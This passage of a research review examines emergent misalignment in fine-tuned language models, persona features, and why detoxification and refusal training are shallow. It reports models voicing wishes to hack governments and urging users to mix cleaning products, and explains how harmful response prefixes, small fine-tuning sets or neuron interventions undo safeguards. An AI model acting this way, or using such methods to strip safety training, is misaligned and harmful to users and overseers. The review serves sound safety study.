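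Most of the answers were harmless, but the fine-tuned model gave harmful ones much more often than the original GPT-4.1-nano. It wrote that it wanted to hack into government systems, and it encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. These answers had nothing to do with excrement, so the judge cannot have rated them harmful because of that subject. Bostock published plots of the scores but no percentages, and one reader remarked that the average harm score had barely changed.

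Bostock later added a control by fine-tuning the model on Claude's normal answers to the same questions. The control model gave fewer harmful answers, which suggests that the crude theme made a difference.

However, the model also had to change more to fit the crude answers than the normal ones. Its loss started at about 6 nats on the crude answers and about 3 on the normal ones. A nat is the unit of next-token loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of 3 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 1 in 20. At 6 nats, the probability is about 1 in 400. Both runs ended near 1 nat, so the loss fell by about 5 nats on the crude answers and 2 on the normal ones.

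By this measure, the crude answers changed the model about two and a half times as much. The experiments with ordinary datasets showed that larger changes to the weights tend to damage refusal more, whatever the data. The harmful answers could therefore come from the crude theme, the larger change, or both. A better control would use harmless answers that are free of crudeness and initially as improbable to the model as the crude ones.

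A reader tried something similar by rewriting the crude answers in the language of non-dual meditation, describing the manure and the farmer as one consciousness. The initial loss on this data was even higher, at about 7 nats, yet the fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers than Bostock's. Its answers no longer included wishes to hack things or recommendations to mix cleaning products. When the reader reworded the answers without the mystical language, the harmful outputs remained.

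The follow-up counts against the idea that improbable training data is enough on its own to cause the original effect. It does not show that the crude theme caused it, because the rewriting also gave the model a serene manner. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model replied that power is an illusion. Another reader objected that the model had probably learned to talk like a mystic and had learned little about excrement. The follow-up is also informal work by one person, and it does not report a final loss, so how much the model changed in total is unknown.

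Gupta and colleagues ran the only formal replication. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 200 scatological answers, 47 of its 1,039 coherent answers (4.5%) were misaligned. They describe no control model fine-tuned on normal answers. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, commented on Bostock's post that fine-tuning on benign data can cause 1–2% misalignment on such tests. The 4.5% rate is higher, but the gap is no larger than the differences caused by changing the judge.

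### The persona explanation

Both experiments fit an explanation that OpenAI researchers had proposed in June 2025. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many consistent characters, or personas, from patient teachers to fictional villains, because this helps it predict text. Alignment makes the helpful assistant the usual persona, but fine-tuning can shift the mixture towards another. If the new examples are unlike anything the assistant would write, making a different persona more likely is an easy way to lower the loss. The model then also adopts that persona's other habits, even on subjects that the examples never mention.

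This would explain why most of the swearing model's answers were coarse but harmless, since plenty of people swear without meaning any harm. A person who deliberately hides security holes in a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active on the test questions after fine-tuning, and artificially strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused misconduct.

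The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", activates strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misaligned behaviour. These interventions show that the feature has a causal effect on behaviour, although strong interventions can also make the answers incoherent.

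Several of the other nine leading features concern tone, including sarcastic advice, satire and scathing reviews. Some of the features that control GPT-4o's tone therefore also influence its conduct, as the crude-language experiments suggest. But the training data here was bad advice and bad code, and the test measured malice and illegal suggestions, not rudeness. The name of the feature discussed above is also an interpretation. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, calls it the "misaligned persona".

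The feature also indicates that alignment suppressed this villainous character rather than removing it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the base model, and the feature it found still worked in the aligned model, so alignment had left at least some of the mechanism behind the character in place.

Wang and colleagues found further support using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong advice or insecure code. It became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The model had no villain's text to copy, so the character probably came from what it already knew.

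### How quickly the model recovered

Wang and colleagues also found that alignment is easy to restore. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code.

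The symmetry objection applies here too, and the persona explanation can account for it because the model can keep both characters. Recovery was also incomplete across a wider range of misconduct, with some behaviours still not back to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the spread of misconduct, while data on the original subject reverses more of the training that caused it.

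Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such a recovery can depend on a superficial feature, the length of the answers. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. This is a reason to check the effect of answer length in OpenAI's result too, though it doesn't refute that result, which used a different model and different data. Bostock's crude and normal answers may also have differed in length.

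A model can also pass the usual test without having recovered. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which, after some remedies, models behaved well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the original training.

### Rival explanations

Readers of Bostock's post proposed several explanations that do not assume a villainous persona. The simplest is that the model forgets its safety training. But as another reader pointed out, nearly all fine-tuned models should then become misaligned. Secure code should also have done as much damage as insecure code. In Anders Woodruff's experiment, which is a closer comparison for matters of taste, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences led to 15.9% misaligned answers. Popular preferences expressed in the same contexts had much less effect.

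Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence against the idea that losing safety training is the whole cause. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o with almost no training to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

A more refined proposal is that models represent "normal" and "aligned" behaviour in partly overlapping ways, so training that makes a model odd also makes it somewhat less aligned. The datasets that reduced alignment seem to be the ones to which a model would assign the lowest probability. The meditation follow-up is hard to reconcile with this view, since its answers were the oddest of all.

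One reader argued almost the reverse of the forgetting theory. The training data of recent base models includes a lot of text about chatbots, from which the models learn how an assistant normally talks. On this view, answers about excrement are so unlike normal assistant speech that the model treats them as coming from an assistant in abnormal circumstances, such as the "evil ChatGPT" that people post online after tricking a chatbot, and imitates that character. This is a more specific version of the persona explanation. It fits Bostock's model, which expressed a wish to hack governments, better than the swearing model, whose answers resembled those of a coarse person. The toxic persona feature also activates strongly on prompts that try to trick a model into playing such a role.

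Another possibility is that a model learns about good taste, manners and morality together, without clearly separating them. Fine-tuning that rewards one kind of answer people disapprove of may then make other kinds more likely, because separating them would take a more precise change to the weights. This explanation predicts more of whatever people dislike, while the persona explanation predicts answers that fit a recognisable character. The swearing model's political opinions fit the persona explanation better, but that evidence comes from one person's reading of one model's answers.

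The swear words themselves might also cause the abuse. Once a model has written one, hostile text becomes a more likely continuation, so the model could drift into abuse without any lasting change of character. *megasilverfist's Shortform* (2025) describes a plan to test this by giving a model without the fine-tuning the start of a profane answer, up to the first swear word, and letting it continue. If its continuations turned as nasty as the fine-tuned model's, the words alone would be enough to explain the abuse.

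### Tests from 2026

Later research has focused on harmful data, so it tests these explanations only indirectly. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including insecure code and wrong financial advice, and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately. Their collection includes Bostock's answers about excrement, but these were not among the 13 datasets, which each needed at least 4,000 examples.

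One of the eight measures tests for abusive and toxic content, using requests for insults and hate speech and toxic statements that the model can accept or reject. The researchers express each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means that every coherent answer is now abusive. The average change across the datasets was 0.64 for Ministral 3, 0.31 for Llama 3.3 and zero for Qwen3.8. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no change in misconduct overall.

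Training on bad content can therefore make a model more abusive, just as training on swearing made one somewhat malicious. The persona explanation and the tangled-norms explanation each predict an effect in both directions, so the result does not distinguish between them. The test also uses hateful prompts, and a model that accepts a toxic statement when asked might never be rude unprompted.

In the same study, models trained on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions, yet they had become measurably more discriminatory. The crude-language experiments relied on these questions, so they may have missed similar changes.

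*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) offers an explanation closer to the problem with Bostock's control. Models generally mastered the new task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. But *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

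Evidence for personas has also grown, but it has complicated the explanation. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that a persona direction also causes emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, so the finding is not limited to GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning not only selects a darker character but also blurs the differences between the characters a model can play and makes each of them less consistent. The swearing model's answers were often less coherent than normal, which might be a mild form of the same damage.

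None of this work isolates the effect of crude language. A fair test would compare fine-tuning on friendly swearing with fine-tuning on a polite style that is equally improbable under the model. Both sets of answers would contain the same facts and be the same length, and the comparison would be repeated over several training runs. If the model produced insults and malice only after training on the swearing, neither the amount of training nor the improbability of the style could explain the difference.

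## What detoxification changes inside the model

Researchers can also check whether the network components that produce toxic words survive detoxification and still work.

### How a network produces a toxic word

In GPT-2 Medium, each token's vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the network compares the result with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best become the most probable next tokens.

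Part of what a layer adds comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons per layer. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and for an incoming vector $x$ the MLP adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x).$$

The activation $m_i$ is large when $x$ points in the same direction as the key vector. The function $g$ passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones to small negative values. The value vector determines which words the neuron makes more or less likely. If $e_w$ is the stored vector for the word $w$, the neuron's direct effect is to multiply the word's unnormalised probability by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$. A neuron whose value vector points towards the stored vectors of insults therefore makes insults more likely whenever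 it is active.

To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction and scores a text by how far the model's internal vector for that text points in that direction. They used a collection of 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held out from training. The words closest to the probe's direction are mostly obscenities. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the same direction. Some promote swear words, and others promote sexual vocabulary, contempt for someone's intelligence or accusations of cowardice.

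A probe can find a direction that accompanies toxicity without causing it, so the direction's effect on the output has to be tested separately. Subtracting this direction from the last layer's vectors lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting just one of the toxic value vectors lowered it to 0.305.

### DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons in place

DPO did slightly better than these subtractions, lowering the score to 0.208. Yet Lee and colleagues found that it barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means exactly the same direction. DPO did change how strongly those neurons responded to provocative prompts.

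The researchers trace this to an offset, a small extra vector that the earlier layers now add. It moves $x$ away from the region where the toxic keys respond, in about the same direction for every prompt. Most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic neuron had shifted in the *opposite* direction to the offset, which surprised the researchers. These shifts still produce the offset because most neurons are inactive at any moment, and in GPT-2 the function $g$ gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector has moved by $-d$, that shift contributes $+0.1d$. Thousands of these contributions add up to a useful offset, although no single weight has moved much.

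The old word choices still rank high after detoxification. In the three published examples of prompts that led GPT-2 to produce an obscenity, the DPO model produces an inoffensive word instead, but the obscenity remains among its five most likely candidates.

To confirm their account, Lee and colleagues intervened on the toxic neurons of the DPO model. Its toxicity returned to 0.458, while its perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed. The intervention involved no training on new text, so GPT-2's ability to write toxic text must have survived DPO. The close match with the original 0.453 means less, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention and did not try the same intervention on the original GPT-2.

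They suggest that we should expect DPO to bypass the toxic neurons because its loss penalises drifting far from the starting model. Many tiny changes preserve almost everything else the model has learned, whereas large changes to a few components might disturb it. In an earlier study, fine-tuning without this penalty instead produced localised changes in the models' late layers.

This is a hypothesis, and the small changes could have other causes. The penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, so it restrains the weights only indirectly. A low learning rate or a short run would also keep the weights close to where they started, and this run stopped after about 6,000 of the 24,576 training pairs. REPO also preserves predictions on clean text but edits the network more deeply, so a method can preserve ordinary behaviour without leaving the weights almost unchanged. Training with several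 penalty strengths at the same learning rate would test the hypothesis directly.

### Most of the effect comes from other neurons

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that manually suppressing the toxic neurons fails to reproduce most of DPO's effect, though it should if DPO works by suppressing them. The paper partly corrects the GPT-2 study led by Andrew Lee, who is also one of its senior authors.

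They trained four base models with DPO on the same toxic and clean pairs. Then they ran each original model with selected neurons fixed at their average activation in the DPO version, a technique called activation patching. The table shows average toxicity scores from Detoxify, which are not comparable with the Perspective scores above. The toxic neurons here are the 256 whose value vectors align best with the toxicity probe.

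| Model | Original | After DPO | Original, toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Original, four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

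The toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, and very little of it in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons.

Yang and colleagues sort these shifts into four groups. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the overlap between its value vector and the toxic direction, and each of these two numbers can be positive or negative. DPO lowers the activation of neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity, even if it was already negative, and raises the activation of neurons whose value vectors point away from it. The GPT-2 study had considered only neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations. All such neurons together account for about 41% of the effect in GPT-2, and adding those with anti-toxic value vectors and negative activations brings the total to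 98%.

Patching all four groups matches or beats DPO in most of the models, but this is a weak test of the grouping. By definition, the four groups contain every neuron that contributed less to toxicity after DPO, which is 52% to 58% of all neurons, and the rest contributed more. Patching the four groups therefore copies all the helpful changes and none of the unhelpful ones, which should work about as well as DPO however one sorts the neurons.

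A second experiment is more convincing because it used nothing from the DPO models. The researchers selected the 55% of neurons most aligned with or against the toxic direction and adjusted their activations by 1%, up or down depending on the group. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models. The adjustment also made ordinary text somewhat worse, with Llama's overlap with real Wikipedia continuations falling from 0.225 to 0.196. Very small changes are evidently enough to suppress toxic wording if they are made across many well-chosen neurons.

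Much of Lee and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds, but not their claim that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by deactivating a few toxic neurons. DPO does leave the toxic value vectors almost unchanged, and it reduces toxicity through small adjustments throughout the network. Yang and colleagues found equally slight changes to the value vectors in their larger models.

Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disruption anywhere in the network could reactivate them. They didn't test this by fine-tuning. One could equally argue that an effect spread over 100,000 neurons is robust, because disturbing a few of them changes little. The relearning test on GPT-2 Medium gives their prediction little support, since training on clean examples after DPO restored almost none of the toxicity, though those examples closely resembled the detoxification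 data.

The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions for GPT-2, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, and the four groups no longer made sense. Hate speech and obscenity may therefore depend on partly different changes.

### The first few words of a refusal

These studies concern base models trained only to avoid toxic wording. Commercial chat models are also trained to refuse, and that training appears shallow in a different way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

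Refusals tend to start the same way. The Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time on its own, 16.4% when its response was started with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it was started with a slightly longer apology. For Gemma's base model, the longer apology cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned how refusals continue from the many in its training text, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening more likely.

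To see whether developers' training took this shortcut, the researchers compared the aligned and base models on harmful answers $y$ to requests $x$. At each position $k$ they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

which measures how much the two models' predictions differ once the first $k-1$ tokens are in place. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. When an answer already had five harmful tokens, the aligned Llama 2 went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and with 40 harmful tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

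The training process plausibly explains this. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than complying and then changing their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what it would write after one.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changes the predictions for those same early tokens most. Llama 2's share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned with a loss that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens, the share was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. This is good evidence that refusal breaks down mainly at the start of the answer.

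To make refusal deeper, the researchers trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Harmful continuations after 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the model's safeguards. The number of tokens alignment affects is therefore only part of the explanation.

All these measurements concern compliance. Toxic wording probably works differently, because politeness has no stock opening and an insult can come anywhere in a sentence. In the GPT-2 examples, the DPO model departs from the original model at the word where the obscenity would have come. A token-by-token comparison on toxic continuations would show whether detoxification acts mainly at such points or changes the whole text.

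### A refusal pathway that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts

Guo and colleagues, who repaired damaged refusal with ten examples, also looked for where harmless fine-tuning does the damage. In September 2026 they traced it to a narrow pathway that leads to the model's output. They measured how sensitive refusal is to changes in each block of weights, using the matrix

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

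where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to harmful request $i$. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ indicates how strongly refusal responds to a small change in the most sensitive direction. If a few eigenvalues dominate, refusal depends on only a few directions, and the researchers call it "low-rank".

Refusal was more concentrated than the ability to answer science questions, with the most sensitive direction accounting for 49% of the total measured sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science. Safety training made refusal about 100 times less sensitive in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered this sensitivity further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

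The researchers also decoded the vectors at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended higher. Fine-tuning seems to have outweighed the tendency to refuse without erasing it.

The patching experiment copied the safe model's final-layer vector into the damaged model at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. This result is less informative than it looks, because very little computation follows the final layer, so copying its vector almost guarantees copying the choice of first word. Patches in earlier layers had less effect, which is consistent with a late pathway. But these patches changed only one position, so later layers could still draw on unpatched vectors from the rest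 of the prompt.

In the standard Llama 3.1 chat model, full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%, but it also lowered the score on a broad knowledge exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA on 100 examples, the exam score was 68.2% and harmful answers stayed low, at 2.4%. With LoRA on 5,000 examples, harmful answers reached 44.8%, while the exam score fell only to 65.3%. This last result is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile than the full fine-tuning result, because harmful answers rose sharply with little loss of general knowledge.

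### How much the last layer can do alone

Chen and colleagues measured how much of alignment is superficial by retraining only the last linear layer of a base model. If the retrained model recovers half of the improvement that alignment brought on a task, they count that half as superficial.

The table gives this share for four pairs of base and aligned models, worked out from the published scores.

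| Task | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 2 (13 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) | Qwen (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Answering truthfully | 94% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| School mathematics | 53% | 62% | 25% | 38% |

For the two Llama models together, Chen and colleagues report 58% for mathematics and 78% for truthfulness. In one mathematics example, the modified model formatted its answer as neatly as the aligned model but added up the total incorrectly, so the last layer can supply the format of a good answer but not the calculation.

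Even a share of 100% for toxicity doesn't show that the developers' own training was shallow, because a network with its toxic neurons destroyed would also score zero. The last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model, so it is not small.

In the same study, a few well-chosen example answers in the prompt reduced the measured toxicity of both Llama 2 base models and of Mistral to 0.00. This changed no weights, so the components that produce abuse were still intact. A low toxicity score is therefore not evidence that those components have been removed.

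A correction learned on the smaller Llama 2 also worked on the larger one, where it reduced toxicity from 0.85 to 0.00. The correction adjusts only the final word scores, not the network's internal vectors. Avoiding toxic text on this test therefore seems to need little more than a general preference for some words over others, which can transfer from one model to another.

### What "thin" means

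Researchers who call alignment thin, shallow or superficial may mean that it affects only a few tokens, acts along only a few directions, or barely changes the weights. Chen and colleagues mean that the last layer alone can produce alignment. These properties can occur separately. DPO made tiny changes to GPT-2's weights, but in every layer. Retraining only the last layer leaves the other layers unchanged but can change many weights. A refusal may differ from compliance mainly in its first five words, even if recognising the request as harmful requires most of the network.

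The idea of a few directions is the hardest to pin down. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO is a low-rank steering mechanism, which pushes a model's internal vectors in certain directions without rewriting what it believes. In the simplest version, DPO adds the same vector to every internal state:

$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d.$$

*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that this assumes a common $d$ for all the training examples, which nothing guarantees. To make one word more likely than another, training can push the final vector towards the first word's stored vector and away from the second's. The direction of that push is fixed for a given pair of words but differs from pair to pair. The formula is also only a local approximation.

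A single direction may represent toxic wording fairly well, because toxic words have similar stored vectors. Yang and colleagues replaced their probe with the average vector of five obscene words minus that of five friendly ones, and their small adjustments still roughly matched DPO. OpenAI's persona feature is also a single direction with a broad effect on behaviour.

A change confined to a few directions can still involve many neurons and layers. *Alignment may be localized*, a small study posted on LessWrong, found that the effect of preference training was low-rank and clustered around the middle layers. Transplanting those layers into the base model made it favour the responses that people had preferred. This seems to conflict with the widespread shifts that Yang and colleagues found, but the LessWrong study chose its layers with LASSO regression, which favours using few predictors.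 When neighbouring layers carry similar signals, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others, so the effect can look more concentrated than it is. The study also examined general preferences, which may work differently from toxicity.

### Why small weight changes do not prove suppression

DPO could in principle have disabled the mechanism behind the toxic style even though it hardly changed the weights. GPT-2's toxicity fell by more than half after barely detectable changes, so small changes can have large effects. A cosine similarity of 0.99 also allows a vector to change by about 14% of its length. The similarity needs a baseline, too. If teaching GPT-2 something completely new with the same amount of training also left it above 0.99, it would not be evidence about whether DPO removed anything.

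Research on unlearning confirms that the distance a model's weights move is a poor predictor of how much forgotten material returns. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made small Llama 3.2 models forget facts about invented authors, then fine-tuned them to see how much returned. Two methods, NPO and RMU, moved the larger model's weights almost equally far, by 1.51 and 1.49. After the same fine-tuning, the score for recovered text rose by 0.20 with NPO and 0.70 with RMU. Across 24 models treated with existing methods, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.10. The correlation with recovery was −0.74 for a measure of whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for the forgotten facts than for other text.

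This also qualifies the earlier finding that image classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their weights further. Randomly damaging the weights also moves them far, but it doesn't selectively remove anything.

Fine-tuning updates each weight in proportion to the activity of its input, so text that leaves an input inactive cannot change the weights attached to it. A small edit to weights that only abusive text uses could therefore survive a lot of polite fine-tuning. DPO's changes are spread over neurons that ordinary text also uses, so fine-tuning on ordinary text can alter them. By this reasoning, DPO's detoxification is fragile more because of where the changes are than because they are small.

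Reading a model's internal states is a more direct test than measuring its weights, but the results can also conflict with other evidence. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), editing stopped a model from producing a memorised secret, but a probe could still read the secret from the model's internal states without error. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, but 50 steps of training on related text that omitted the secret did not bring it back at all. A probe is even less conclusive for toxic style, since polite models also represent insults.

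The main evidence for suppression in GPT-2 is therefore the intervention that returned toxicity to 0.458 without any training. The similarity of the weights is much weaker evidence. For larger models, the evidence is less direct. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues copied activations from the DPO model into the original model, which shows how DPO lowers toxicity. Copying the original model's activations into the DPO model would show whether the toxic style of Llama 3.1 or Mistral can also return without retraining.

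## Theories of why so few examples suffice

The survival of GPT-2's toxic neurons after DPO would not explain why ten examples can be enough to bring toxic wording back. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms that might. Fine-tuning may shift the balance between characters the model already contains, it may return the model towards behaviour learned from its much larger pretraining data, and it may gradually move the weights in a few directions on which safety depends. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on refusal, bad advice and film reviews, so they may not apply to toxic wording.

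### Shifting the weights in a mixture

The persona explanation has a simple mathematical form. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a model's probability for a text as a weighted sum of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one. For toxic style this becomes

$$P(x) = w\,P_{\text{toxic}}(x) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{polite}}(x).$$

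Such a split always exists, because the training text comes from many sources and anyone can sort them into two groups. It becomes a theory only if we also assume that training changes the weight $w$ but does not change the two components. Under that assumption, alignment makes $w$ small, and fine-tuning on insults makes it large again.

To see how quickly, treat each example as evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, $n$ independent examples multiply the odds of the toxic component by the ratio of the probabilities that the two components give to each example:

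$$\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{toxic}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{polite}}(x_i)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If $d$ is the average of $\log\big(P_{\text{toxic}}(x_i)/P_{\text{polite}}(x_i)\big)$ over the examples, then

$$\log\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \log\frac{w_0}{1-w_0} + n\,d.$$

Suppose alignment has reduced the toxic weight to 0.0001, a log-odds of about −9.2. If $d = 1$, a typical example is about 2.7 times as probable under the toxic component, and the odds are roughly even after 9 examples. If $d = 0.1$, this takes about 92 examples. A weight of exactly zero has a log-odds of minus infinity, and no number of examples can raise it.

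The change is also sudden. With $d = 1$, the toxic weight is only 1.5% after five examples, but 69% after ten and 99.7% after fifteen. Stronger suppression helps little because the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the starting weight. Cutting that weight from one in 10,000 to one in a million makes abuse a hundred times rarer, but adds fewer than five examples to the number needed at $d = 1$. Real insults probably have a much larger $d$. If the toxic component gives an obscenity a probability of 1 in 100 and the polite one gives it 1 in 100,000, that word alone contributes 6.9.

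The best quantitative support comes from experiments with prompting, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 up to 128 example answers from a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other characters, then measured how often it answered new questions in character. The rate followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Pushing the model's internal states towards the character shifted the whole curve, as a change in the starting odds should. Their version of the formula, fitted to part of the data, predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98.

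In their version, however, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root of $n$, for instance, even odds at $d = 1$ would take 85 examples, not 9. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the Bayesian picture is more than an idealisation, because researchers have observed trained transformers updating such probabilities. It still calls its claim about what a model represents internally a hypothesis.

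Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to training. They predict that training on a request and an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. This would explain why insecure code doesn't make a model misaligned if the user asked for it. In terms of the formula, $d$ drops to nearly zero, because a helpful assistant would write such code too. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete the account is. A small experiment could test it on toxic style. If the account is right, training on ten insults that a user requested for a play should bring back less abuse than training on the same ten insults given unprovoked.

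### Where the mixture breaks down

The derivation is an idealisation, since gradient descent is not Bayesian updating. A network doesn't store a number $w$, and raising the learning rate or repeating the same ten examples changes the result without adding evidence. Gradient descent also alters the components themselves. Reweighting fixed components would not produce the blurring of characters that *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports.

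Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, test fairly directly whether one weight is enough. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If fine-tuning changed only one weight, two copies of a model that gave unsafe medical advice equally often would also give unsafe repair advice equally often, however the researchers had trained them.

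Training all the layers produced nearly this result. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, the two rates fell close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The pairs covered unsafe advice and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Changing the learning rate, the training time or the use of LoRA mostly moved a model along the line.

But the slope of the line depended on which layers were trained. For medicine and repairs, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. A model can therefore become just as dangerous on medicine while its advice on repairs changes less. The choice of layers hardly mattered for sycophancy, which a single weight fits reasonably well. Unsafe advice seems to need several weights that usually change together.

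Ordinary data is harder for the mixture account to explain. Polite text should have a negative $d$ and make a model even less toxic, yet fine-tuning on Dolly made five of six aligned models more toxic. The account can fit this result if we choose different components, such as an assistant and a writer who continues whatever text comes first, and assume that Dolly's answers are more probable under the writer. This may well be right, but if we can choose the components after seeing the result, the account can explain almost anything. A real test would require fixing the components and their probabilities for the training text before fine-tuning.

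### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility of alignment to the size of the pretraining data. Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. Encoding a token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gives it probability $p$, so a model with a low training loss is also a good compressor.

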